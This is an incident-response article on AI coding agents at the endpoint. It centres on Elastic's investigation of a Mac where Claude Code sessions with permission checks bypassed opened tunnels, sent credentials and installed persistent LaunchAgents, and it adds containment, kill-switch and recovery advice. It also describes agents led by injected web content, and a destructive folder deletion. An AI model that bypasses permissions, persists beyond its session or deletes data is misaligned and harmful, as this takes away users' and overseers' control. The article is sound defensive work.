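Even credential rules need a few narrow exceptions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) sorts false alarms by cause, and one group involves ordinary access to credentials and configuration files. In one example, a detector blocked an agent skill for sending an API key to the service that had issued it. Elastic similarly notes that Claude Code reads its own login token from the keychain, which its documentation describes as normal. An exception should cover only that token, and the EDR product should still record the event, since an injected command could read the token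 too.

Elastic also uses what it calls a building-block rule to record the programs that agents start, including routine ones such as `git status`. Analysts use these records as background when they investigate a more serious alert.

### Two explanations for the same Mac

Elastic's investigation of a developer's Mac in July 2026 shows that a team can have a lot of evidence and still be unable to tell what happened. The case involved tunnels, which give a program on a laptop a public web address. The laptop opens an outgoing connection to a tunnel provider, and the provider sends visitors' requests back through that connection, so nobody has to open the firewall to incoming connections.

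On 20 July, Elastic's software flagged VPN and tunnel programs on the Mac as malicious, though such alerts can be false alarms when the VPN software is commercial. The next day, a Python script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data. The `cat` program also wrote to the file where Claude Code keeps notes between sessions. Elastic thinks the agent may have been updating its own notes. On 22 July, the number of programs that agents started rose sharply.

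The main activity took place on 23 July, in Claude Code sessions that included an option for bypassing permission checks. A shell under Claude Code repeatedly requested a login page through localhost.run, a free tunnel service, until the page responded. It then sent a username and password and fetched a spending summary. Another command logged in through a Cloudflare tunnel and requested figures labelled "spend" and "ads".

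The session also started `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program, to publish a service running on the Mac. Elastic had not captured the program's arguments, so its analysts could only reconstruct a typical command. They also found ngrok, another tunnel program, in the project folder.

Finally, the session installed LaunchAgents, which are files that tell macOS to start programs automatically for a user. Their names suggested that they kept a server and its tunnels running. One was a watchdog that ran every 60 seconds. The session also searched the list of running processes for related programs.

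Several Elastic rules fired on the unusual connections, the process search and the startup persistence, but none covered the whole sequence. Analysts found the case both through the poor reputation of a domain the Mac had contacted and through a group of behavioural alerts.

The harmless explanation is that a developer had an advertising dashboard on the Mac and used Claude Code to publish and monitor it. The free tunnel services, the spending figures and the names of the LaunchAgents fit this explanation. The repeated requests to the login page would then be checks that the site was up.

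The other explanation is that someone was using the agent to gain lasting access to a private application. The login loop resembles malware contacting its operator, and the tunnels and LaunchAgents would keep the access open after a restart. The commands also contained the Russian word for "check", but that is weak evidence because a Russian-speaking developer could have written it.

Elastic concluded that the evidence fitted both explanations. It still recommends treating such a case as high severity, because a private administration tool may be open to the internet either way. The password also appeared in the command line, so anyone with access to the process records could read it.

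The conversation with Claude Code might have settled the question. If the user had asked the agent to publish the dashboard and keep it online, most of the activity would have an innocent explanation, but the same process records would point to an attack if the instruction had come from a web page.

### What an investigator needs to find out

The following table combines questions from *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* with others that the Elastic case raises.

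| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Which user, device and agent ran the command? | The process tree with full arguments, including any option that turns off permission checks |
| What did the user ask for, and what else did the agent read? | The agent's conversation log, including tool responses |
| Did a control block the action or only record it? | Decisions by the command gate and the EDR product, and the settings at the time |
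| What did the command change or send? | File and network events, and logs from any outside service it contacted |
| What will continue after the session ends? | Startup items, scheduled jobs, and the agent's notes, hooks and settings |
| Did related activity happen earlier or on other machines? | Several weeks of events from across the company |

If a command is still deleting or sending data, the team should stop it before collecting evidence. It should then copy the conversation log promptly, because the agent can usually change or delete a log in the user's home folder.

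The conversation log can help distinguish an injected command from a hallucinated one. If a `curl` command sent a file to an unfamiliar address, the investigator can search the log for where that address first appeared. If it first appeared in a web page the agent fetched, the page may have contained an injection, and the investigator should read the surrounding text. If a command deleted the wrong folder, earlier tool responses may show where the agent's mistake about the folder began.

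The time range also matters, because an investigator who looked only at 23 July on Elastic's Mac would have missed the tunnel programs from three days before. Elastic advises analysts to identify the type of each outside service early and to consider the whole session rather than rely on a domain's reputation. If the evidence supports two explanations, the case notes should include both.

These records often contain passwords and private conversations, so the company should restrict who can read them.

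### Stopping the damage and recovering

During a deletion, the team should immediately end both the agent program, so that it can't issue new commands, and every process it started. Closing the agent's window may leave a child process running. Listing the child processes first helps, because on macOS and Linux a process gets a new parent when its old one ends, and the live process tree then no longer connects it to the agent.

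The team also has to remove anything that would restart the activity. On Elastic's Mac, ending Claude Code would have left the LaunchAgents in place, and macOS would have kept running the watchdog every minute.

Isolating the machine cuts its network access, usually leaving only the connection to the EDR product. This stops uploads, closes tunnels and disconnects the agent from a model that runs in the cloud. But a script that is already deleting local files doesn't need the network, so isolation alone would not have saved the C: drive in the empty-folder case.

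The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike introduced a "kill switch" for agents on 3 November 2026. CrowdStrike says administrators can use the switch to stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to their company's network, with every action logged. However, the announcement says the switch will stop agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, says the gateway function cuts off access to chosen AI models and providers, and lists enforcement by type of agent as "coming soon".

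If the switch only cuts off the model, the agent can't choose another command, but a command already running may continue. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no test results or response times. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the harder problem is knowing which agent to stop in time. The `rmdir` command had an ordinary description, and the user didn't notice the damage for about an hour, so an administrator would have needed an alert before a kill switch could help.

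Next, the team should use a different machine to replace every credential that the agent may have exposed, including passwords in files it read or commands it ran, and any tokens it found. The team should also cancel the old credentials, because a new password doesn't always end existing logins or disable old tokens. On Elastic's Mac, the dashboard password would need replacing under either explanation, but that would not be enough while the tunnels were still open.

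To recover deleted files, the company needs a backup that the agent could not reach, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost along with its production data. It is safer to keep backups in a separate account and retain old versions for a fixed period, during which the developer's credentials can't delete them. The company should practise restoring a project before it needs to.

The backup used to restore the project should predate the agent's first harmful action, which may have come before the first alert. Someone should check the restored project's rules files, hooks and saved notes for planted instructions before an agent starts work there. Otherwise the agent could read the same instructions and issue the same command again.
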